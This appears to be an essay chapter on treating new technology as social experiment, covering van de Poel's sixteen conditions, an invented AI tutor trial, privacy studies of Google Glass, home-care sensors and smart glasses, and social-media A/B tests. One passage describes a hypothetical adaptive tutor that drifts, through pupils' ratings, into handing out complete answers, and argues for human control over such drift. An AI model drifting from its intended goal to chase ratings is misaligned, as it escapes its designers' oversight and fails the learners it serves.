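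Similar cases are hard to arrange, though. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Su Song proposed testing ginseng by having two people run, only one of whom had eaten it, to see who got out of breath first. With only two runners, the result may just show who was fitter. Larger groups deal with that problem, but researchers might still put the healthier people in one group, perhaps without noticing, so they now assign people by chance, which is called randomisation. The first clinical trial to combine randomisation with other modern methods appeared in 1948. Researchers also try to keep doctors and evaluators from knowing who received which treatment, since people tend to see what they expect. Technology trials can rarely conceal the treatment this fully, because pupils know when they are using an AI tutor.

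Even a well-controlled comparison may be unrealistic. Selected patients in a specialist clinic can respond differently from the patients of an ordinary family doctor, and volunteers who try out a gadget can respond differently from ordinary users.

Hansson's first criterion sets the more serious limit on learning about values. An action-guiding experiment starts from a goal that people already have, such as higher marks, so it supports only the weaker of the two claims discussed earlier, that trials inform value judgements.

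### Steering and stopping

Laboratory researchers decide what to study, under which conditions, and when to start and stop, but they would learn nothing if they also decided the outcome. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes argues that this account of experiments assumes that experimenters stand outside what they are studying and intervene in it.

Few technologies in society fit this picture. An electricity supply consists of cables, power stations, laws, bills, insurance and operators, and it works only if all of these fit together. Kroes calls this a socio-technical system. People disagree about what such a system is for, and therefore about where its boundaries lie. The operators are part of the system, and they may go on strike or depart from a protocol they think is wrong. Other people inside it redesign their own part without asking anyone. The whole system may also behave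 in ways nobody could have predicted from its parts, as some engineers say of large blackouts.

Stopping a trial also may not undo its effects, and sometimes a trial can't be stopped. Engineers who load a beam until it buckles can end the test, but the beam stays bent. The organisers of the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, ended it early when they saw what it was doing to people, but the operators who ran the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster lost control of the reactor.

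These are reasons to be modest about steering a technology, but it is still worth attempting. Doorn and colleagues report that Schiaffonati, a philosopher of computing, distinguishes control before release, which relies on anticipation, from control after release, which means correcting the technology once people are using it. Israel's ministry could have exercised control after release without a comparison group, by agreeing beforehand on a number of deaths that would bring the old limit back.

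### Controlled, Darwinian and generative trials

Randomised trials are only one way to experiment. In *Varieties of experimentalism*, Ansell and Bartenberger (2016) surveyed how several disciplines use the word "experiment" and found three logics, which they call controlled, Darwinian and generative. A table in *Understanding how city networks are leveraging climate action* compares them. Suppose an education ministry wants to try an AI tutor.

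In a controlled trial, the ministry gives the tutor to some pupils and not to others, keeps everything else as similar as it can, and measures the difference between the two groups. It wants to learn what effect the tutor has and hopes the finding will hold elsewhere. A result showing no benefit is acceptable, since the researchers are not supposed to influence the outcome.

In a Darwinian trial, the ministry lets a hundred schools use the tutor however they like and sees which arrangements survive. Variety matters more here than control, and most of the arrangements will probably fail. The ministry may find a good arrangement without knowing why it is good.

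In a generative trial, one school and the developer work on the tutor together, changing it repeatedly until it works. Whether it works often depends on what the people involved expect. This makes a generative trial the most natural setting for revising a value, because teachers who say "this is not what we wanted" are commenting on the goal as well as the software. It is also the setting in which people can most easily convince themselves that the tutor has succeeded when it has not.

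Ansell and Bartenberger (2014), in *Expanding the Toolkit of Experimentation*, accept that randomised trials are valuable for isolating causes but object to treating them as the gold standard for every purpose. Their objection seems right for technology trials, though neither of the other two logics can replace a comparison when people disagree about what caused what.

Kroes thinks that something close to the generative kind, which Ansell calls a design experiment, suits new technologies best. In a design experiment, nobody has full control, practitioners become experimenters, and everyone keeps refining the intervention. But Kroes worries that if people change the technology partway through, they are no longer studying the same thing, and it becomes unclear what they have learned about which version. For example, a school that changed its tutor eleven times in a term may end up with a better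 tutor without knowing which changes helped.

In a chapter of *New Perspectives on Technology in Society* (2017), Kroes gives more credit to this kind of learning. Kroes defines a practical experiment as one that aims first to bring something about in the world and only secondarily to gain knowledge. People who run one may learn to adjust their means to the goal, or the goal to their means. Kroes objects that Hansson ties experiments to repeatable regularities of the form "to get Y, do X", which leaves out what people learn from a single case by analogy. The option of adjusting the goal matters most here. The walker who gave up on the lake when she saw the log did this, but Hansson's criteria don't allow for it.

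### What people can learn without control

According to van de Poel, most introductions of technology are experiments only de facto. Companies, governments, engineers and users each play a part, and no trained experimenter is in charge. These experiments therefore usually lack control in both senses, with no comparison group and no single party who can steer or stop what happens. In 1921, the sociologist Albion Small made a similar remark about all of social science, where he said we mostly "have our experiments arranged for us".

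People can still learn from these experiments by trial and error, as the builders of the Gothic cathedrals did between about 1140 and 1350. They made the pillars of each new cathedral somewhat slimmer than the last and looked for signs of strain, such as cracks in the mortar, which showed them where to put flying buttresses. They could learn this way without a control group or a modern theory of structures because they changed one building at a time and a crack in the mortar had few possible explanations.

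Social effects are seldom so easy to read. If marks rise in the year a school introduces an AI tutor, the cause may be the tutor, a new head teacher or an easier exam. An uncontrolled experiment is therefore a poor way to measure how much a technology has changed something, but a better way to learn what can happen, because one clear case is enough to show that. If pupils at one school use the tutor to write cruel messages about a classmate, other schools can watch for the same problem. Uncontrolled use can also reveal concerns that nobody had thought to measure.

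### Where the sixteen conditions come from

Van de Poel looked to medicine to learn what would make a de facto experiment responsible. Martin and Schinzinger had already borrowed informed consent from medicine, but individual consent works poorly when a technology affects whole populations. Van de Poel therefore turned to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's more general principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just.

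Van de Poel next checked these principles against three sets of rules for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, which responded to Nazi experiments on people; the Declaration of Helsinki; and the part of the Common Rule, a United States regulation, that tells ethics boards when to approve a study. Van de Poel labelled each article with the principle or principles behind it. Nearly every obligation fitted. The rest concerned who has to carry out a duty, so van de Poel added responsibility as a further label. The Nuremberg Code contains no obligations of justice, while the other two, which have been revised repeatedly, contain several. The values of research ethics have evidently changed through experience.

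Van de Poel then grouped similar obligations and asked whether each made sense for technology. Some, such as the duty to monitor, carried over almost unchanged, but others had to be adapted. Medical researchers must show that benefits outweigh risks, which is impossible when some of the risks are unknown, so van de Poel asks only that people can reasonably expect social benefits. Medical codes also require qualified experimenters, but a technology in society has no single experimenter, so van de Poel asks instead for a clear division of responsibilities. Three further conditions draw mostly on writers on gradual change: Karl Popper for scaling up in steps, Collingridge for flexibility, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky for protecting resilience. Wildavsky thought that people who try to prevent every foreseeable risk may become worse at coping with surprises.

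Van de Poel arranges the sixteen conditions by principle. Arranged by purpose, they look like this:

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Learning | Monitor data and risks, with care for privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; scale up deliberately; keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in; divide responsibilities clearly |
| Justifying the trial and limiting harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; contain risks as far as is reasonable; do not undermine resilience; have reason to expect social benefits |
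| Giving people a say | Inform participants; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let participants influence the trial; let them withdraw |
| Fairness | Spare, protect or specially benefit vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or, failing that, compensate for it |

Van de Poel treats each condition as binding unless there is a stronger moral reason against it, and expects people to revise the list if following it often leads to bad results. The list is therefore a set of hypotheses in Dewey's sense. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* has since applied it to AI at work, and Doorn and colleagues mention a proposal to add conditions for cases in which the main danger is deliberate attack. The list's origins in research ethics give it some credibility, but they are not evidence that trials which meet the conditions teach people more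 than trials which do not. Such a comparison would be hard to arrange.

### The conditions that serve learning

People can learn only from what somebody notices and records. Following a few measures chosen at the start is enough for learning about expected effects, but it will miss anything those measures don't cover. If people are to learn about values from a trial, somebody also needs to watch and listen without a fixed list, and participants need a way to report what bothers them. More monitoring means less privacy, which is why van de Poel puts both into one condition.

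In *Social learning in the bioeconomy*, Asveld and Stemerding (2017) recommend scaling up in steps and remaining adaptable as the two ways to make learning possible, and apply both to Ecover's algae oil. One of the main disputes in that case was about how the innovation would develop. Critics who fear what an industry will do in ten years have little reason to be reassured by a small trial, unless the company also says at what points it will decide whether to expand and what would make it stop.

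A trial must stay flexible enough for people to change course based on what they learn. They lose this flexibility through lock-in, when they stop considering the alternatives to a technology or can no longer switch to them without great difficulty. For example, a school that has dismissed its human tutors and bought a five-year licence can't act on the results of even an excellent evaluation in the second year.

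Van de Poel asks that those in charge of an experiment be willing to stop it as well as able to. They may have the power to act and not use it, as with the cap on biofuels. Written limits, agreed before anyone has much to lose, are probably the best protection against this. Doorn and colleagues report that another philosopher, Jan Bergen, is stricter and holds that an experiment is responsible only if people can both stop it and undo its consequences. Van de Poel's list allows compensation where harm cannot be reversed. Bergen's demand would rule out many experiments, including any that could waste a year of a child's schooling, since that year cannot be given back.

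Many parties take part in a trial, so their responsibilities must be clear. Otherwise the developer, the school and the ministry may each assume that one of the others is watching for problems when nobody is. Somebody has to collect the observations, interpret them and have the authority to act on them, though these need not be the same person. Participants' influence, which Van de Poel lists as a requirement of autonomy, also matters for learning, because an evaluation run only by the people who commissioned the technology will tend to use their idea of success.

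Some of these conditions conflict with the methods for isolating causes. Flexibility encourages people to change the technology during the trial, which is what worried Kroes. A workable compromise is to change the design only between stages and record which version people used when. Safety problems have to be an exception. If a tutor starts giving dangerous advice, its operators should fix it at once and accept the damage to the data.

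### Making moral learning an aim

None of the sixteen conditions requires anyone to learn about values, so a trial could meet them all and still deal only with accidents and costs. Van de Poel discusses this kind of learning in "Moral Experimentation with New Technology", a chapter in *New Perspectives on Technology in Society*. In *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, Asveld compares the idea with two older approaches. One is strategic niche management, in which a technology develops in a protected setting, and the other seeks resilience by keeping a diversity of options. Both already helped people learn about a technology's effects and the institutions it needs, and van de Poel's approach adds moral learning.

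*COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments* takes from van de Poel the requirement that organisers gather participants' experiences and have people discuss and interpret them, because having an experience is not enough to learn from it. The paper describes a moral experiment as a collective and structured process in which two or more otherwise similar groups have different direct experiences of the same moral problem. For instance, two similar nursing homes might adopt different rules on visits during an epidemic. Residents, families and staff would then compare what it had been like to live under each rule, as well as the number of infections.

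This borrows the comparison group from controlled trials but uses it for a different purpose, since the groups differ in what they can report as well as in what researchers can measure. According to the same paper, a moral experiment must test a hypothesis and be more than trial and error. Van de Poel's 2016 framework instead describes learning from technology as trial and error, not hypothesis testing. A hypothesis such as "fewer infections justify shorter visits" gives people something definite to disagree with after living under the rule. But people who look only for evidence about their hypothesis may overlook what they most need to learn. A sensible design would state its hypotheses and also leave room for unexpected findings.

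### Why AI systems may need meta-values

Unlike a drug, some AI systems change during a trial. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel identifies three properties that such systems share with people and that most machines lack. They act on their surroundings and take in signals from them, they can change how they operate on their own, and as a result they adapt.

A system that adapts can change itself so that, under normal circumstances, it stops furthering a value its makers designed it for. Van de Poel calls this disembodying a value. Suppose a developer builds a tutoring program to make pupils think for themselves, and lets it adjust to their ratings. Pupils tired of homework give the highest ratings to complete answers. After a few months the program gives complete answers, although nobody decided that it should.

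Van de Poel argues that people should keep control over how the system changes. He rejects the alternative of building moral reasoning into the system so that it keeps itself within bounds, partly because designers who add complexity to gain control often produce more unintended consequences. He calls the requirements for human control meta-values, and the candidates are reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency.

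Reversibility here means that people can return the system to an earlier state, for example because it regularly stores versions of itself. This requires much less than Bergen does. Restoring last autumn's version of the tutor does not make up for what pupils failed to learn in the winter, and van de Poel says it would be unrealistic to require all consequences to be reversible. Transparency as a meta-value requires an explanation of how the system came to decide differently from before, so that people know which version to go back to and how to prevent the same drift from recurring. This differs from the explanation of each decision that a court using an AI system will want.

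Van de Poel wants designers to build in meta-values as fixed constraints that the system cannot lose as it adapts. He deliberately leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm. What counts as fair or harmful depends on the context and may change, so people should remain free to revise it, and the meta-values protect that freedom. Testing some values always means holding others fixed for the time being, and the ability to correct mistakes is a reasonable one to hold fixed. Calling it immutable is harder to defend, and may seem odd for someone so close to Dewey, because people might also learn from experience that their idea of reversibility was wrong.

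For the same reason, van de Poel thinks that AI systems should generally leave people room to intervene, to use the system in their own way and to follow priorities that its designers did not share. Engineers usually try to limit what users can do. For example, a chain saw will not run unless the user presses a switch above the rear handle, which keeps both hands away from the chain. Van de Poel accepts that restriction because the gain in safety is worth it. Leaving such room makes misuse easier, and van de Poel grants that the right amount differs from case to case.

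When a model changes only because its developer releases a new version, the change is reversible only if the developer keeps the old version available to users.

### An invented example: an AI tutor

The following trial and its numbers are invented. A town wants to know whether an AI tutor helps 13-year-olds with mathematics. It has 400 pupils of that age in 16 classes of 25. The organisers list three values the tutor should serve: learning, privacy and equal access. They draw lots to choose 200 pupils who will use the tutor for homework, while the other 200 do homework as before. The developer switches off the tutor's ability to adapt, so that everyone uses the same version for all twelve weeks. This makes the result easier to interpret, but a little less realistic if the tutor sold later adapts. The school board promises in writing to end the trial if the tutor group falls clearly behind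 in a test halfway through.

At the end all the pupils take a test marked out of 100, and the markers do not know who had the tutor. The tutor group averages 66 and the other group 61. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, a measure of how widely pupils differ. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, known as its standard error, is then

15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5 points.

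If the tutor made no difference, a gap of 5 points or more would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand such trials. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true effect runs from about 2 to 8 points. Because the organisers assigned the tutor by lot, they can rule out that the gap arose from keener pupils choosing it. They have established that this version of the tutor, used for twelve weeks in this town, raised scores on this test.

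The organisers have also paid someone to sit in classrooms and at the homework club without a list of things to look for. In the fifth week she notes that the room has gone quiet. Pupils who used to ask a neighbour now ask the tutor. One boy, good at mathematics and not especially popular, tells her that nobody needs him any more. This change does not fall under learning, privacy or equal access, and the test could not have picked it up, but the observer noticed it because she was not limited to a list.

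The open observation raised the question of whether pupils with the tutor help classmates less, but one observer's impression could be wrong. For the last four weeks, the organisers therefore ask all 400 pupils to record how often they help a classmate. Pupils with the tutor report 1.2 times a week on average, and the others 2.8. The difference of 1.6 is a rough estimate, and it amounts to about 320 fewer acts of help a week among the 200 pupils with the tutor.

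The answer is rough because pupils from both groups sit in the same classes, a problem Kroes would recognise. When half the class stops asking for help, the other half has fewer people to help, so 2.8 may already be lower than it was before the trial, and the true loss may be larger than 1.6. The organisers could have avoided this by giving the tutor to whole classes, but then they would have been comparing eight classes with eight, and two or three very good teachers could have accounted for much of the gap in scores.

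The board now has to decide whether to buy the tutor. One member says that pupils help one another in order to learn, and that they are evidently learning more while helping each other less. On that view only the marks matter, and the 5-point gain already accounts for any learning lost because pupils helped each other less. Others say that children should get used to helping one another whether or not it improves their marks. On that view there is a trade-off between marks and help. A trial with 40,000 pupils would measure both more precisely, but it would not show how much help is worth giving up for higher marks.

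The board could look for a design that avoids the choice, such as a tutor that suggests asking a classmate before it gives a hint. But the 5-point gain was measured with the old tutor, so the town would need another stage to find out what the new one does. The board could also show both figures to the pupils, parents and teachers who lived through the twelve weeks and ask what they think now. They know more about the quiet room than the board does. But some of the pupils have also grown fond of getting an answer at once, and the board would have to find out whether their opinions came from that fondness or from what they know about the room.

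## Google Glass and home-care sensors: how early use changed what people meant by privacy

The tutor trial was invented, but researchers in the Netherlands have studied how people's ideas of privacy changed as they encountered two real devices. These were Google Glass, camera glasses that most people knew only from the internet, and motion sensors that care workers used in their clients' homes.

### Google Glass from 2013 to 2023

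Google Glass was an eyeglass frame with a small display above the right eye, a camera, a microphone and an internet connection. In 2013 Google began selling an early version, the Explorer Edition, for $1,500. The buyers were developers and several thousand other people in the United States who had told Google how they would use it. Google collected their reactions and updated the software, so the release resembled a technology trial in some ways, but the people in front of the camera had not signed up to take part. Van de Poel cites the introduction of Glass as a clear example of an experimental technology.

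Google had thought mainly about the wearer's privacy. It said Glass was meant to "put you back in control of your technology", including the wearer's own data. This familiar idea of privacy as control over information about oneself suits wearers, who can change the settings, but doesn't protect the people around them. Those people couldn't clearly tell from the outside of the device whether it was recording, and they grew suspicious of wearers in cinemas, on dates and in gym locker rooms.

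A bar in Seattle banned Glass in March 2013, before the Explorers had received theirs. Critics called the wearers "Glassholes". In 2014 Google used the word in a list of advice for Explorers, which included asking permission before filming people. Google had already announced that it would not approve facial recognition apps for the device.

Google stopped selling the Explorer Edition in January 2015. Privacy was not the only reason, since the glasses were also expensive, the battery ran down quickly and many owners found little use for them. In 2017 Google brought out a version for businesses, whose staff could, for example, read assembly instructions with both hands free. In a factory the employer decides who wears the glasses and where, and few strangers walk past. Google stopped selling that version in 2023.

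### What people meant by privacy when they discussed Glass

In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) studied online discussions about Glass to see how people were giving privacy new meanings. Both philosophers use an approach called technological mediation, which holds that technologies help shape how people see the world and act in it. In one of Verbeek's examples, the way an ultrasound scan shows a fetus affects what the parents think they are responsible for deciding. In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, Kudina (2023) argues that technologies can also affect what people's values mean, although she does not treat technologies as moral agents in their own right.

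If that is correct, the control dilemma is worse than Collingridge thought, because nobody knows early on what people will later mean by privacy when they judge a technology.

Online discussions suited the study because people were arguing about Glass while it was new and rare, before opinion had settled. Kudina and Verbeek call this "morality in the making". The study looked for the meanings people expressed, so it doesn't show how common each one was in the population.

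Defining privacy as control over one's own information did not fit the situation of people around someone wearing Google Glass, and the discussions brought out several other meanings. The example for each meaning is invented.

- Civil inattention is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a courtesy between strangers, who notice one another and then look away. A man on a train cannot tell whether the Glass wearer opposite has looked away, because the camera may still be running.
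- Privacy also gives people room to build an identity. A teacher may be happy to sing badly in front of friends, but would not do it in front of the pupils who might see a recording.
- Some concerns were about sharing experiences online. One guest who posts a film of a dinner has decided for all the others who else gets to see it.
- Other concerns were about remembering and forgetting. Passers-by soon forget a couple's quarrel in the street, unless one of them filmed it.

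All four meanings concern relations between people, and better settings for the wearer would not help with any of them.

The main weakness of this evidence is that many of the commenters had only watched a video. They were describing how they imagined life among Glass wearers, and people can misjudge how they will react to a situation they have only imagined. Commenters are also self-selected, and some exaggerate to get attention. In addition, no one knows what the same people meant by privacy a year earlier.

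It is also unclear how new these meanings were. Goffman described civil inattention in 1963, so Glass may have made people notice an old courtesy because it had stopped working. Kudina's account allows for this, since she includes revealing and reaffirming existing meanings among the ways technologies affect values. But if Glass only revealed an existing meaning, "changed" is a strong word. An interpretation of privacy that people applied only to Glass would also not count as value change, which has to last.

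Kudina's book devotes a chapter to interpretative phenomenological analysis, in which researchers closely examine how individuals make sense of an experience. Researchers could use this method with people who had worn Glass for months, or had lived with someone who did, to learn whether the concerns persisted once people were used to the device.

### Between scenarios and social experiments

Kudina and Verbeek offer their approach as an alternative to two existing responses to the control dilemma. They consider scenarios of moral change too speculative to be reliable, and they object that social experiments, which steer a technology while people are already using it, give up on anticipating its later implications. Studying early use is meant to avoid both faults. Researchers watch how people respond to an existing device, see which values it challenges, and predict only a short way ahead.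 For example, a company that had read the discussions about Glass could have predicted that bystanders would object to the next camera glasses too.

Van de Poel would probably reply that early anticipation is worthwhile, since he calls it a "laudable" goal and objects only to relying on it. His sixteen conditions also require some foresight, because people must look ahead to have reason to expect social benefits. He lists Kudina and Verbeek's study among the ways to anticipate value change, which he recommends alongside adjustable design.

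Van de Poel's version of the experimental approach keeps some anticipation, but the criticism that it discards anticipation has some force. He bases several of his conditions on proceeding in small steps "rather than anticipation", and he words the condition about benefits so that it demands less foresight. A company could meet every condition without asking how its product might change what people mean by privacy.

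Van de Poel could also point out that nobody can study early use until somebody has released the technology. Kudina and Verbeek learned from a social experiment that Google ran on strangers. Commenters who had only seen a video were responding to something much like a scenario, although the device in it was real. How much the method improves on scenarios therefore depends on whose reactions the researchers collect, since people who have worn the glasses, or sat opposite someone wearing them, can report what happened to them.

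### Sensors in the homes of frail elderly people

The care workers in *A Modest Art* (Kamphof, 2015) had that kind of experience. Between September 2010 and January 2013, Kamphof followed three home-care organisations in the south of the Netherlands as they introduced a monitoring system for frail elderly clients. Motion sensors recorded when clients slept, ate, used the toilet and moved about. The system looked for sudden or gradual changes that might mean a health problem, showed the patterns on a password-protected website and sent alerts to the care workers' phones. The organisations hoped the system would help clients live at home longer.

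Kamphof attended the training sessions and the team meetings over the following nine months, interviewed five care workers in depth, and spoke to managers and trainers of similar projects. At the start, the care workers were uneasy about their clients' privacy and openly wondered whether the system was acceptable, but they could not say exactly what was wrong. Dewey would have called this an indeterminate situation. Trainers and managers told the care workers they would come to see the advantages.

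Many did come to like the system, often to their own surprise. If that were all, it might only show that they had got used to it. But they went on worrying about privacy, and they changed how they worked because of it. Kamphof found six meanings of privacy in what they did:

- Personal dignity. Clients are often too ashamed to mention problems such as diarrhoea. A care worker who had seen an irregular pattern could raise the subject and spare the client from having to ask for help.
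- Psychic space. Clients tended to forget the sensors. An alert at night might mean pain, or only that someone liked staying up late, and care workers stopped mentioning data that made no difference to the care.
- A personal perspective. Some clients said they had slept badly when the sensors suggested otherwise. If nothing serious seemed wrong, care workers let it go. "She doesn't have to let me in on everything," one of them said.
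- Control over one's life. When something did need discussing, some care workers explained what they had seen and let the client help decide what to do.
- A gift of trust. Many care workers felt closer to clients who let them see so much, and were grateful to them.
- Ways of looking and not looking. Care workers ignored data on exactly where and when a client did things at home, except in emergencies. They thought it wrong to look just for the sake of looking.

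At first, the care workers often thought that respect required them to tell clients everything the system showed. But this upset clients, because it reminded them that someone was watching. The care workers concluded that they had to decide for themselves what to mention. This comes close to Dewey's picture of a value as a hypothesis, since they tried out one idea of privacy and found that it failed. They also stopped assuming that watching people who cannot look back is always disrespectful, once they saw that the data could protect a client's dignity.

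While they revised some of their ideas, they kept believing that a good care relationship depends on trust, and they used that belief to judge whether a new way of working was acceptable. This fits the limited claim defended earlier, that people can test one value while holding others fixed.

Kamphof's evidence also has gaps. Using the system was voluntary at this stage, and some care workers quietly never used it, so the findings come mostly from those who were willing to try. Care workers did not discuss privacy as such, and Kamphof sorted their practices into six meanings of privacy. Some of their solutions are also questionable. Care workers who felt uncomfortable raising an observation with a client asked relatives or colleagues instead, which passes on information about the client. Not reminding clients of the sensors makes clients calmer, but also less aware of being monitored. The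 study shows how care workers revised their idea of privacy, but it provides much less evidence about whether their clients would have agreed.

Sharon (2015), in *Towards a Phenomenology of Technologically Mediated Moral Change*, questioned how far Kamphof's study departs from earlier work. Kamphof had argued that people rework values through practical activity, and that philosophers such as Swierstra put too much weight on open deliberation. Sharon replied that the care workers did deliberate, since they held meetings and made decisions, and that Swierstra's account also includes experimenting. Sharon saw the difference as one of scale. The contraceptive pill affected the morals of whole societies, while here the value of privacy changed for one group of professionals in one region. Sharon called this a "micro-event" and suggested trying the care workers' solutions elsewhere. Until that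 is done, it remains unknown whether the change carries over to new situations, which it must do to count as value change.

In a published response, Kamphof agreed that the study supplemented earlier accounts and said more about the clients. Many feared lying helpless after a fall but also resented being seen as people who needed constant observation. One client waved goodnight to the sensors and told them they could stop for the night. Kamphof also blamed the design. The developers had drawn inspiration from villagers who checked each morning whether an isolated neighbour's chimney was smoking. But clients easily forget the sensors, which send data elsewhere for others to interpret, and in Kamphof's view this design treats old people as incompetent. A display in the home could let clients see and discuss their own data. The care workers could work around these faults because their managers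 let them experiment, but Kamphof warned that they might have less freedom if insurers had access to the data.

Other studies have asked older people directly, with mixed results. *Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place*, from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, reports that clients had few privacy concerns. One felt safer with sensors than when certain care staff had held keys to everybody's door. Relatives worried more about the clients' privacy than the clients did. But in the review *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments*, which covers 70 publications, confidentiality came up in 24 studies, and in all 24 older people thought the technologies harmed it. The review separates confidentiality from two other senses of privacy, which are freedom from surveillance and respect for a person's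 integrity and identity. These senses are close to some of Kamphof's meanings, which makes it less likely that the Dutch care workers were an unusual case.

Kamphof's findings also overlap with the discussions of Glass. Kamphof compares the care workers' rule against looking just for the sake of looking to civil inattention, the courtesy that people felt was missing when they faced a Glass wearer. The two studies used different devices and very different evidence, but their authors share much of the same philosophical background, so they may have been ready to find privacy in relationships.

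### Camera glasses with AI assistants

In *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans*, Klosowski (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the industry had mostly failed with smart glasses for a decade before Meta's models grew beyond a niche market within about a year. Wearers can film, take calls, translate speech and ask an AI assistant about what is in front of them. If people had learned something lasting about privacy from Glass, it should show in how companies designed the new devices and how the public and regulators received them.

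Glass looked odd enough that bystanders knew when to be suspicious, but manufacturers seem to have learned from it mainly that people dislike glasses that look like computers. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2026), notes in a document for the G7 countries' privacy regulators that manufacturers now aim for designs that people cannot tell from ordinary glasses.

Meta's glasses have a light that comes on during recording, which Glass lacked. In principle, this answers the 2013 complaint. Hamburg's privacy regulator took the glasses apart and published a 53-page report in September 2026. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the regulator found that people nearby usually cannot tell when they are being recorded, because the light is often too dim to notice. The designers had turned a value into a requirement and met that requirement, but bystanders were hardly better off.

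Public reactions to recent smart glasses have been much like those of 2013. Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reported in July that online criticism was affecting whether owners wore their glasses at all. TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons* argues that patchwork bans will not solve the privacy problem. CNIL surveyed 2,128 people in France in January 2026, and its *Smart glasses* describes the devices as arousing both curiosity and mistrust. A 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians, cited in *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*, found that owners thought smart glasses improved their self-image and social ties, while non-users feared for their privacy and for social life.

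In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, took up bystanders' concerns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). The statement warns that the glasses allow almost invisible recording and that their microphones can pick up conversations the wearer is not part of. People may object to being filmed even when they can recognise the glasses, and they may behave less spontaneously because someone could be filming. A brighter recording light would not remove this last concern, which resembles the relational meanings of privacy in the Glass discussions.

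The remedies mostly address the first worry. Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* lists bright lights, sounds and spoken cues among the signals the board wants. B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026), a Danish news report, says the board also wants common industry standards and campaigns to teach people what the glasses look like, but that its statement is not legally binding. The Hamburg regulator held that wearers as well as Meta must get bystanders' permission, while Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, reports that the board will not let manufacturers leave their legal duties to wearers. European data protection law does not apply to purely personal or household recording, so some wearers may have no duty to get permission.

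There is little evidence that regulators' current position on bystanders puts into practice a lesson society learned in 2013. European law already required organisations to tell people when they collected data about them, and regulators could have reached the same position if Glass had never existed. But bystanders' objections returned when a similar device appeared, after more than ten years in which people had grown used to phone cameras everywhere. That counts against the idea that the commenters of 2013 were merely startled by something new.

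Politicians have not settled how much weight to give these objections. In October, Dent (2026) reported in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* that US senators had asked Meta how it was dealing with these risks. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) describes a divided European Union. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common position on smart glasses, citing facial recognition, weak protection for bystanders and new forms of gender violence. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that safeguards are needed but said she was confident in the existing rules.

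Member states are backing changes to data protection law that would make it easier for companies to train AI models on personal data, which could include footage from smart glasses. The changes would explicitly let companies rely on their "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent, and would remove people's unconditional right to object. Bystanders already struggle to use their rights because they often do not know who was wearing the glasses.

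## Social media feeds: what randomised experiments show about behaviour and about values

Nobody assigned Google Glass to people at random, so researchers had to infer its effects from comments and interviews. But social media companies can run controlled trials on their own users, with samples that few universities could recruit. They use these trials to improve their feeds (the streams of posts that people see when they open a platform) and the ranking algorithms that choose and order those posts.

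### How a platform tests a feed

Suppose engineers try a new ranking algorithm in an A/B test, which is a randomised trial of two versions of a product.

1. Software assigns each user at random to the old version (A) or the new one (B), for instance by account number.
2. For some days or weeks it records a chosen metric, such as minutes of use per day, or retention, which is the share of users who keep coming back.
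3. If B scores reliably higher, the company gives it to everyone, and the next new version has to beat B.

Users' behaviour also guides the algorithm. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked each tweet by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

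Randomly assigning users to feed A or feed B shows whether B caused a difference in behaviour, but not whether the difference is an improvement. B might add three minutes a day and also lower the share of users who call their time on the platform well spent. A company that measures success in minutes will keep B, while one that uses the survey will return to A. Each company decided what counted as success when it chose its metric, before any user had seen B. A test that records only minutes leaves out users' own assessment of their time, just as the policy that judged biofuels only by their emissions left out their other effects.

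A company that measures success by engagement relies on revealed preference, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) shows how this can mislead even a well-meaning company. It models a platform that wants to benefit its users but sees only what they do, while the users often choose things in the moment that they do not want on the whole. In the model, people may have long sessions and get very little out of them, and engagement may rise with each change until users suddenly quit. Some changes raise both engagement and happiness, but the platform cannot identify them from engagement figures alone.

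*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarises a workshop of experts from industry and academia, reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention. It also reports that platforms can raise retention further by asking users which items they want to see. This gives companies a commercial reason to look beyond engagement, but they are still asking users what they want because the answers help with retention.

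### The emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 people who used the site in English, changing feeds to find out whether friends' emotions would affect users' own. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. It left out some of friends' positive posts from one group's feeds and some of friends' negative posts from another's. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user's account number. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that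 week.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every ten thousand they wrote. When the software hid negative posts, people wrote fewer negative words and more positive ones. The larger effects were 0.02 standard deviations. The paper gives the smallest as 0.001, although its test statistic implies about 0.01.

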